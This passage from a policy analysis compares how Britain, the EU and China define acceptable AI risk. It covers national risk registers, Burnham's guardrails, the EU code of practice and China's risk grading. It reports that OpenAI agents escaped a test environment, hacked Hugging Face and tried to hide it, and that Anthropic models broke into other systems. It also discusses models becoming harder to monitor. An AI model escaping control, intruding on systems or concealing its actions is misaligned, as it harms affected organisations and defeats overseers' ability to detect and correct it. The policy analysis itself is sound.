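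By September the government's position had begun to shift. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later in September, Narayan told Fortune that testing was "good but clearly insufficient" (Ahmed, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, 2026).

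On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out new measures. The government would consider how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, as part of its work on a cybersecurity bill. It would also explore whether that regime should cover AI systems that evade human oversight, and plan a response to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

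That instruction is close to what companies had already promised in Seoul. The response it calls for is clear, but the instruction uses the word "adequately" instead of a probability, and no British official has the power to enforce it.

### How the National Risk Register scores a disaster

Britain already publishes rough probabilities for other catastrophes in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and score it from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. They used these bands in the 2023 edition:

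| Score | Likelihood of the scenario | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

Officials estimate likelihood over five years for accidents and natural disasters, and over two years for deliberate attacks. Impact combines deaths, injuries, economic cost and several other kinds of damage, and the top score for deaths applies above 1,000. In 2023, officials put the chance of a pandemic at 5–25% and rated its impact as catastrophic.

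These scores cover the first four parts of the five-part test, but they are forecasts rather than limits. The government's estimate that a pandemic has a 5–25% probability doesn't mean that it finds this risk acceptable. Still, the register shows that British officials are willing to publish a probability for a catastrophe even when they are very unsure of it.

They have not done so for AI. In a written answer in February 2026, Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, said that the 2025 register mentioned AI only as a "chronic risk", meaning a long-term challenge (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Loss-of-control scenarios appeared in a separate register kept by the science department.

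The UK government published the current edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July and added seven risks. Defence Online (2026) lists five of them: cyberattacks on data infrastructure, on water systems and on police systems; a large digital failure; and interference in democracy. The most severe risks overall are a pandemic and the loss of drinking water, according to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026). None of these is an AI catastrophe, so AI probably still has no separate score.

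AI could cause several of the scored disasters, though. Someone could use a model to attack a water company or start an epidemic. The register would then cover the disaster without showing AI's part in it. If officials raised the likelihood of a pandemic from 5% to 10% because of AI, the score would stay at 4, and readers would not know that anything had changed.

Scoring AI separately would at least force ministers to be more specific. In July, Narayan called the existential scenario "a pretty low-probability scenario" that he took seriously because the impact would be so high. On the register's scale, he would have had to choose a band. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the risk above 10%, according to Ahmed. Narayan's estimate would be at least 50 times lower than that if he meant less than 0.2%, but fairly close to it if he meant 5%.

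The scale has its own limits because officials designed it for more ordinary emergencies. A 1-in-1,000 chance and a 1-in-a-billion chance both score 1 for likelihood, and an accident that kills 2,000 people gets the same score for deaths as human extinction. To score an AI catastrophe usefully, officials would need to add bands for lower likelihoods and higher death tolls.

### The committee's first gap

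MPs from three parties called for a risk threshold on 18 November 2026, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, the first being "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". They wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

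This reverses the approach Britain had promoted since 2023, under which companies set their own thresholds. It also resembles Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 demand for published guidelines on nuclear risk.

Several of the other gaps depend on the first. The MPs found that the government has no power to restrict or halt a release, and that developers don't have to prove their models safe beforehand. Filling either gap would require defining "safe".

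The committee calls for limits on both harm and risk. If ministers defined only the harms, Britain's approach would resemble California's law.

The MPs thought that the country might need to combine five approaches: targeted laws, a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Parliament could define the duty broadly and leave an expert body to set the numerical limits, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) already does for factories.

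Governments normally reply to such reports within two months, which gives ministers until about 18 January 2027. Burnham's announcement came first.

### The letter and the four guardrails

The AI Security Institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it. Burnham read two passages from the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

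They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) reports that the institute had once found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, which raises yearly growth from nearly threefold to more than fivefold.

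Neither passage that Burnham read out contains a probability. "Highly uncertain" is an honest description, but the directors could have been just as honest by giving a wide range. An estimate of 5–50% would have expressed great uncertainty while making clear that the danger was not remote.

Burnham responded with four guardrails:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
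2. **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts, possibly working inside the companies, check that developers are managing the risks.
4. **AI for good.** Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to adopt these ideas in a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds its presidency in 2027. The leaders' summit is not until that November, and he accepted that the world couldn't wait that long. The AI Security Institute will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

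Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that the guardrails echoed many of the committee's principles. The guardrails cover incident reporting and independent checks, but they don't fill the first gap the committee identified.

The new standards could include the missing limit, though it will be hard to agree on one internationally. Ahmed reported that the White House had warned G20 members to keep their "hands off" new global regulation. Burnham can set a British limit first without the G20's agreement.

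### What "always" means

Burnham's principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems identifies loss of control as a harm. It doesn't specify how large the loss must be, so a chatbot that ignores an instruction counts the same as a system that shuts down a power grid. "Always" covers every period and seems to set the acceptable probability at zero. The principle doesn't specify which humans must keep control, or what anyone must do if they lose it.

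Nobody can prove that a frontier model has no chance of escaping control, and the institute's directors had just warned that existing techniques might not work on stronger systems. A government with zero tolerance for that risk would have to oppose building those systems at all. Burnham instead asked companies to be open about the dangers and offered to help test their models. His government's implied tolerance is therefore above zero, though nobody outside it can tell how far above. Britain can't stop an American company from training a model, so its inaction reveals less about its tolerance than inaction by the US government would, but Burnham could still have called for a ban.

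The principle makes more sense as a goal. In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, the aim that nobody should be killed or seriously injured on the roads. Sweden kept its roads open, set interim targets for reducing deaths by fixed dates, and used the goal to justify safer junctions and lower speed limits. Burnham's principle could guide policy in a similar way, but it has no interim targets yet.

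It is also unclear what would count as a breach. Suppose a company is testing a model that is not allowed to use the internet. The model finds a gap in its restrictions, posts one harmless message on a public website, and stops. The table shows how the general principle and part of the first guardrail would each apply to two versions of this event and to one case of misuse.

| Event | "Humans must always retain control" | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in |
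|---|---|---|
| Engineers notice the message within 20 minutes and close the gap | Breached, for up to 20 minutes | Met |
| Engineers find the message in old records a month later | Breached | Breached |
| A terrorist persuades an obedient model to help make a pathogen | Met, since a human is in control | Met only if someone notices in time |

A harmless 20-minute lapse is a failure of national policy under the strict reading, but a success under the lenient one because the engineers caught it. Burnham's first guardrail allows both readings, since it also requires that AI "does what we want", which this model did not do. The terrorist case shows that human control is not enough to prevent a catastrophe, and only the fourth guardrail, on bad actors, addresses that case directly.

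On the strict reading, OpenAI's agents had breached the principle four months before Burnham announced it. According to Rough, they escaped their test environment, hacked into Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. The British government responded by planning a team to deal with such incidents.

Brief, harmless escapes are evidence of how often worse ones might happen. Suppose developers run a model a million times a year, it escapes its limits once in every 1,000 runs, and one escape in 10,000 causes a catastrophe. That makes 1,000 escapes a year, nearly all harmless, and an average of one catastrophe every ten years. Halving the rate of escapes would halve the risk. The near-miss reports that the government proposed in October could supply the rate of escapes, though the share that cause a catastrophe would be much harder to estimate. A principle that humans must "always" keep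 control gives officials no way to use either figure.

Burnham's "tipping point", at which AI can improve itself without human direction, is also hard to locate. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* defines recursive self-improvement as the full automation of AI research, without human intervention. AI agents already write code and run experiments for AI companies, but people still set the priorities and judge the results. If AI did everything else and a person spent five minutes approving each new model, there would still be human intervention. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks two questions that anyone setting an official threshold would have to answer: how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

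### How ministers weigh growth against safety

British officials usually mention growth and safety together. In his January answer about dangerous capabilities, Narayan wrote that the institute's research helps departments reduce risks "whilst ensuring AI delivers on its potential for growth". Jarvis ended his answer about loss of control with a similar promise to "maximise AI's potential for growth". Burnham told MPs that the government was always thinking about "how we maximise the benefit while closing down the risks".

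These aims sometimes support each other. The business committee argued that people and companies won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it, so better safety would bring more growth. This argument is plausible for common failures that users can see, such as a model leaking customers' data. It is less convincing for a rare catastrophe, because a model with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing one would look trustworthy in most years.

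Ministers haven't explained which aim should take priority when the aims conflict. In July the Conservative MP John Cooper asked how the government could be bold without being reckless. Blair McDougall, a business minister, replied that it could be "very bold" in encouraging companies to adopt AI, but did not define recklessness. He also described a bill that would let regulators relax some rules for trials of new technology. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded in September that the government had focused on the growth benefits of AI, although it had taken important steps on some risks, especially those to national security.

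The benefits to growth are also much better quantified than the risks. The business committee quoted an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. It calculated that this could be worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year, and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. These forecasts are very uncertain, and the top of the OECD range is more than three times the bottom. Officials and MPs use them anyway, while describing the risks in the same documents as "serious", "severe" or "low-probability".

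Even if ministers put numbers on both the benefits and the risks of AI, they would still have to choose how to compare them. Suppose a model would add £10 billion a year to the British economy but carry a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing a million people, an average of 100 deaths a year. At HSE's 2001 benchmark of about £1 million for preventing a death, the expected loss is £100 million a year, only 1% of the benefit, so a simple cost-benefit comparison favours release. But HSE's limit for large accidents, extended in a straight line to a million deaths, is 1 in 100 million a year. The model would exceed that limit by a factor of 10,000, and HSE would rule it out whatever the benefit. Ministers have not explained which method they would use for AI.

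## The European Union: a legal duty for developers to define acceptable risk

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a binding law on frontier AI. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Most of the big developers have also signed a code of practice that requires them to define an acceptable level of risk and hold back any model that exceeds it. Neither the law nor the code sets that level.

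### Three kinds of risk in one law

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, much as NIST does. It sets different rules for different kinds of AI, but none of these rules includes a probability.

| Category | Examples | Limit on risk | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring; AI built to exploit people's disabilities | A list of things nobody may do | Legislators wrote the list |
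| High-risk uses | Software that screens job applicants; AI safety parts in machinery | Remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" | Mostly the company that makes the system |
| Systemic risk from general-purpose models | Help with biological weapons; loss of human control | Developers must "assess and mitigate" it | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office |

The AI Act's newest ban suggests how legislators could write one for catastrophic risks, although none of the current bans covers the kind of catastrophe that worries frontier AI researchers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, covers AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026 nobody may sell a system whose design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless it has adequate safeguards. Legislators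 could ban models that give foreseeable and reproducible help with a pathogen in the same way, though they would still have to define "adequate".

For high-risk uses, the developer must remove or reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis, proposes interpreting this duty using Britain's ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule. The comparison is useful, but British regulators combine ALARP with an upper limit on risk, which the AI Act lacks.

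The act covers frontier AI under the category of systemic risk, which it defines as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. This is broader than catastrophic risk, since it includes mass manipulation that kills nobody. It could also be narrower in one respect, because if a model helped someone kill 10,000 people in Brazil, a lawyer could argue that the EU market was barely affected.

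The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the amount that triggers duties in California and South Korea. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. As in South Korea, the threshold determines only which developers have duties.

### The code, step by step

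The act gives little detail on how to assess systemic risk, so the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice, which they finished in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter's drafters included Markus Anderljung and Marta Ziosi, who also co-wrote two of the papers on AI risk thresholds discussed earlier. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

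Suppose that a company has trained a model that knows a lot about virology. Here is how it would follow the code (all the figures are invented):

1. **Identify the risk.** Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company writes a scenario in which a biology graduate with no laboratory experience uses the model to make a known virus.
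2. **Analyse it.** The company gives volunteers a harmless exercise that requires similar skills. With only the internet, 8% succeed, and with the model, 17% do. The company must also "estimate the probability and severity of harm". It estimates that without safeguards the model would carry a yearly chance of 0.1–1% of an outbreak that kills 1,000 or more people.
3. **Define tiers.** These must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company starts tier 1 at a 10% success rate, tier 2 at 20% and tier 3 at 50%.
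4. **Add a safety margin.** Tests can miss abilities, and users can get round safeguards. The company therefore lowers each boundary by five percentage points. Tier 2 now starts at 15%, which puts the model in it.
5. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The company's policy accepts a tier 2 model only if filters stop at least 99% of dangerous requests. Its filters stop 95%, so the risk is unacceptable.
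6. **Act.** A signatory may proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". The company holds the model back, improves its filters until they stop 99.5% of dangerous requests, and repeats the assessment. The model passes.
7. **Report.** The company sends the AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold. One might be the discovery of a reliable way round the filters.

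These steps are stricter than the Seoul commitments. They require a safety margin, which the Seoul text never mentions, and a judgement on the model's overall risk as well as each separate danger. A regulator also receives the reasoning.

The company still chose every important number. A rival with an identical model could start tier 2 at 40%, require no filters below that, and release its model immediately, and it too would have completed all the steps.

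The code requires tiers and safety margins to be "appropriate", which should rule out absurd choices. It defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. But that purpose is to ensure that the risk is acceptable, so the definition is circular. The definition also refers to best practice and the state of the art, which lets the AI Office compare one company with another, though the comparison won't help much if every company is lax.

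The company's own estimate is also inconclusive. If the filters reduce the risk in proportion to the requests they stop, the remaining yearly chance of the outbreak is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 20,000. Britain's limit for large accidents, extended in a straight line, allows an accident with 1,000 deaths once in 100,000 years, which falls inside that range. A British inspector could tell the company that its estimate was too uncertain to show that it met the limit, but the code contains no limit to compare the estimate with.

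The company does not have to give a numerical estimate either. The code offers "X-Y%" as one format but also accepts "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high".

### Where the code does use numbers

The code is more precise about other things. Signatories must protect their models from outside hackers, described as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. This is specific enough for an engineer to design defences. A company must also report a serious incident within two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days for a death.

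Developers must therefore report even a single death, but they are not required to stop at any number or probability of deaths.

The code comes closest to a fixed standard of acceptable risk in its rules on "safe reference models". A developer has fewer duties for a new model if it is at least about as safe as a reference model. Any model on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The code's implied tolerance is therefore at least the risk from a typical model of mid-2025, however high or low that risk was. This baseline is reasonably firm, because a newer model can become a reference only after a full assessment.

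The code's security rules also depend on a moving baseline. A developer doesn't have to follow them for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. There is little point in guarding such a model, since thieves can get a better one for free, but the exemption covers more models each time someone releases a stronger one for download.

### Who checks the developer's answer

The developer judges its own criteria first, but the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can then disagree. Following the code doesn't prevent this, because the code describes itself as a guide and states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has obeyed the law.

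But the AI Office doesn't approve models in advance. A signatory must finalise its safety framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, and give the office a copy within five business days. It must supply a report on the model by the day of release, but if the office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith, it can send most of the report up to 15 business days later. By then millions of people may be using the model, or copying it if it is free to download.

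Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to fix problems and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office can also restrict a model's sale in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in sales, that would be €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

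So far the office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

In October the Commission sent further requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models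 are becoming harder to monitor.

Formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. It had not announced any fine or taken a model off the market under these powers, nor publicly rejected any developer's definition of acceptable risk.

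The investigations may also fail on a legal point. The code calls for developers to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development, but the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape at that stage. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts have doubted this.

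This matters more for loss of control than for misuse. A terrorist usually can't use a model until its developer releases it, but a model could evade human control while still in the laboratory. If the exemption applies, the EU's strictest rules would begin only after one of the most dangerous periods.

Bot Mutiny quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, as saying in October that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This is close to Prime Minister Andy Burnham's principle and has the same gaps, but Virkkunen, unlike Burnham, has officials who can fine companies.

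### Who signed, and whether they should set their own limits

By August 2025 more than 20 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to other parts, particularly those on copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. No major Chinese developer had signed.

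A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does. Meta rejected the code, but that doesn't exempt it from assessing systemic risk. The law may also reach developers that did little after Seoul. Mistral, for example, signed the code and must therefore give the AI Office a safety framework for any model that poses systemic risk.

Critics object that developers have too much control over the process. In November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to develop the capacity to verify companies' claims about computation and test results, and to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market.

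Better verification would catch a company that lied about its test results, but it would not stop one that honestly reported a 1-in-100 chance of an epidemic each year and called that acceptable.

Defenders of this approach reply that developers know their models best, and that the AI Office can reject criteria it considers too weak. This argument has considerable merit. If officials had written detailed biology tests into law in 2024, the tests would probably be useless by now. British nuclear operators also prepare their own safety cases, which inspectors then accept or refuse.

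But those inspectors had published limits. A developer knows more than an official about whether its model can help make a virus and how often its filters fail, but it has no special knowledge of how much risk of an epidemic Europeans should accept. It also has a financial interest in the answer.

The AI Office could still gradually set a limit by rejecting companies' criteria. Suppose it refused a framework that allowed a 1-in-100 yearly chance of an epidemic and accepted one that allowed 1 in 10,000. Its limit would then lie between the two, and other companies could plan around that range if they knew about the decisions. But they might not, because signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove commercially sensitive details.

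The office could instead publish a figure. The code requires signatories to interpret it in line with the office's guidance on the AI Act, so the Commission could probably suggest a maximum level of risk without new legislation. A company could still challenge the figure in court, and the Commission would have to defend it. A challenge might be useful, since it would force both sides to explain publicly what level of risk they consider acceptable.

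### Racing to catch up

EU leaders have been much more specific about how fast they want AI to grow. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 proposed up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and aimed to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It also promised to make the AI Act simpler to follow, but set no target for reducing catastrophic risk.

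The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk uses. Gao gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk AI | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU therefore won't require a recruitment company to judge its remaining risk "acceptable" until the end of 2027. The delay didn't apply to the rules on systemic risk, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on schedule. Legislators who wanted to help European business mostly relaxed the rules that affect thousands of ordinary companies and kept those that affect a few developers, most of them American. This eased the burden on business without weakening protection against catastrophes. Legislators may also find it easier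 to be strict with foreign companies.

On 13 November 2026 EU leaders met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, had said they would discuss how the EU could "strengthen its competitiveness and AI sovereignty" and contribute to international cooperation (The Brussels Times, *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week*, 2026). Their guests were Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped create modern AI (Xinhua, *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks*, 2026). In 2024 Hinton had estimated a 10–20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years.

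Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the meeting that the EU now planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion. The wider goal of technological independence would need at least €500 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) noted in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* that the gigafactory plan was already stalling. Costa stressed the importance of supervising AI, but the leaders announced no level of risk for supervisors to enforce. They plan to return to the subject in February 2027.

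## China: graded risk levels and warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials have put AI incidents on the same emergency list as earthquakes and epidemics. In their main guidance on AI safety, they warn that terrorists could use models to learn about weapons and that humans could lose control of AI. They also grade AI risks on a five-level scale, but the levels have names instead of probabilities. Because the guidance is voluntary, even the highest level doesn't by itself stop anyone from building or releasing a model.

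The main official texts differ mostly in the harms they mention and the responses they call for.

| Official text | Harm it mentions | Response |
|---|---|---|
| National emergency plan (February 2025) | AI security incidents | Monitoring and prevention |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025) | AI risks in general | Countries test for risks, manage them by level and share information on threats |
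| "AI Plus" plan (August 2025) | Opaque models, false answers, discrimination | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Many, including weapons and loss of control | Voluntary safeguards, such as off-switches |
| Communist Party proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (October 2025) | AI risks in general | Better laws, policies and ethical rules |
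| Xi Jinping's remarks to Donald Trump (November 2026) | Loss of human control | Communication and coordination |

### How the five levels work

A standards committee called TC260 publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It has released a new version every September since 2024. The first was a "toolbox" instead of a new law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Version 2.0 added the grading system. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European standards bodies, lists three factors that determine the level (the examples here are invented):

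1. **Application.** A system that controls a power grid is more dangerous than one that recommends films.
2. **Level of intelligence.** An agent that plans and acts alone can do more damage than a program that sorts invoices.
3. **Scale of use.** A fault matters more in a system with 100 million users than in one with 100.

The result is one of five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious.

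These factors suit specific products better than frontier models. A general-purpose model has thousands of applications, and its number of users is a poor guide to the danger because a single terrorist with access to it could start an epidemic. The three factors include neither the probability of a disaster nor the number of people it might kill.

Higher levels are meant to bring stricter safeguards, but SESEC lists no duty or ban for any of them. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that the drafters want each sector's regulator to adapt the grading system to its own field. A transport regulator could therefore forbid AI systems graded "extremely serious" on the roads, but the ban would come from its own rules and might not cover a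 general-purpose model that no single sector is responsible for.

Chinese officials could define the AI risk levels with numbers, as regulators already do for almost the same words in other industries. Under rules from 2007, a workplace accident is "extremely serious" if it kills at least 30 people, seriously injures at least 100, or causes direct losses of at least 100 million yuan. A 2018 national standard for hazardous chemical plants also uses probabilities. It limits the yearly risk of death from a new plant to 3 in 10 million for people in places such as schools and hospitals, and it includes an F-N line for accidents with many deaths.

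TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The official announcement, republished as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), describes updated risk categories and safeguards but no numerical limit. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that the new version puts more emphasis on matching safeguards to the level of risk. Companies would assess themselves, outside bodies would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's technical centre, told CCTV that China still lacked regular professional testing of models' safeguards. Without such tests, assessors will struggle to tell whether a safeguard is strong enough for a given risk level.

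### What "loss of control" covers

China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) noted that the drafters of the framework's first version considered the possibility of AI becoming autonomous and trying to seize control from humans. In version 2.0, the drafters listed human control first among their principles for trustworthy AI and wrote that humans should "retain the final decision-making authority". They recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations".

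An off-switch is a specific response, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham's principle of human control doesn't provide. But the document doesn't define an extreme situation, and a switch only works if people notice the problem before the system has copied itself somewhere else.

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition in Chinese of "loss of control" as applied to AI. It distinguished between a system that stops working as its rules or users intend and one that people can no longer operate and manage.

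In early 2026, Chinese companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an AI agent that anyone can download. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data. That would be loss of control in the first sense but not the second, since the owner could still switch the agent off. Regulators quickly restricted OpenClaw's use in government agencies and state-owned companies, citing data security, although no published level of risk required them to act.

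Version 2.0 recommends excluding sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. The instruction is clear, but a model might still learn a lot about pathogens from ordinary biology papers.

They were less specific about models that anyone can download. They warned that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. According to Sheehan and Singer, their main remedy was to say that assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another "should be strengthened". The government generally supports these releases, so it implicitly tolerates some risk of misuse.

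### Emergency planning and growth targets

The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. Xi's call in April 2025 for early warning and emergency response systems for AI gives this view some support. But the listing is weak evidence of how large a disaster officials have in mind, and it doesn't show how much risk they would accept.

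TC260 has also written emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and cover preparation through recovery. A severity scale helps a company respond to an incident, but doesn't help it decide beforehand how much risk to accept. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the difference between fire escapes and fire-resistant buildings, and want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risk before an emergency.

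The Chinese government's targets for AI growth are much more precise than its targets for safety. The AI Plus plan calls for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but it has no comparable target for safety.

### What public AI services have to pass

China can stop an AI service before the public uses it, a power Britain lacks. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models and pass a security assessment. They must show that a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, competes fairly, respects people's rights, and is transparent and reliable.

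A national standard from April 2025 turns these aims into 31 categories of risk. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it guides the assessments and includes numerical thresholds. An earlier TC260 document, from 2024, illustrates this kind of threshold. It required at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security, not catastrophes.

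That document also asked companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for these abilities. A model could therefore fail for giving too many politically unacceptable answers, yet pass even if it could guide a novice through making a virus.

These pass marks show that Chinese regulators are willing to hold up a product because of a test score. A pass mark for help with pathogens would be a capability threshold backed by a penalty. No federal agency in the United States has set one. But the 2023 rules don't apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so the assessments wouldn't cover one that escaped from a laboratory.

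### The Shanghai red lines

The best-known Chinese "red lines" for catastrophic risk come from researchers. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It builds on the idea of "yellow lines", which *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed as early warnings of more dangerous abilities. Under the framework, a developer adds safeguards and oversight when its model approaches a yellow line. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict further work on it or keep it from the public.

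One of the framework's red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Taken literally, this covers search engines, so applying it requires deciding how much lowering is too much. A developer could set that limit using tests of biological knowledge, which the framework recommends, but the limit would be a capability threshold, not a probability of an epidemic.

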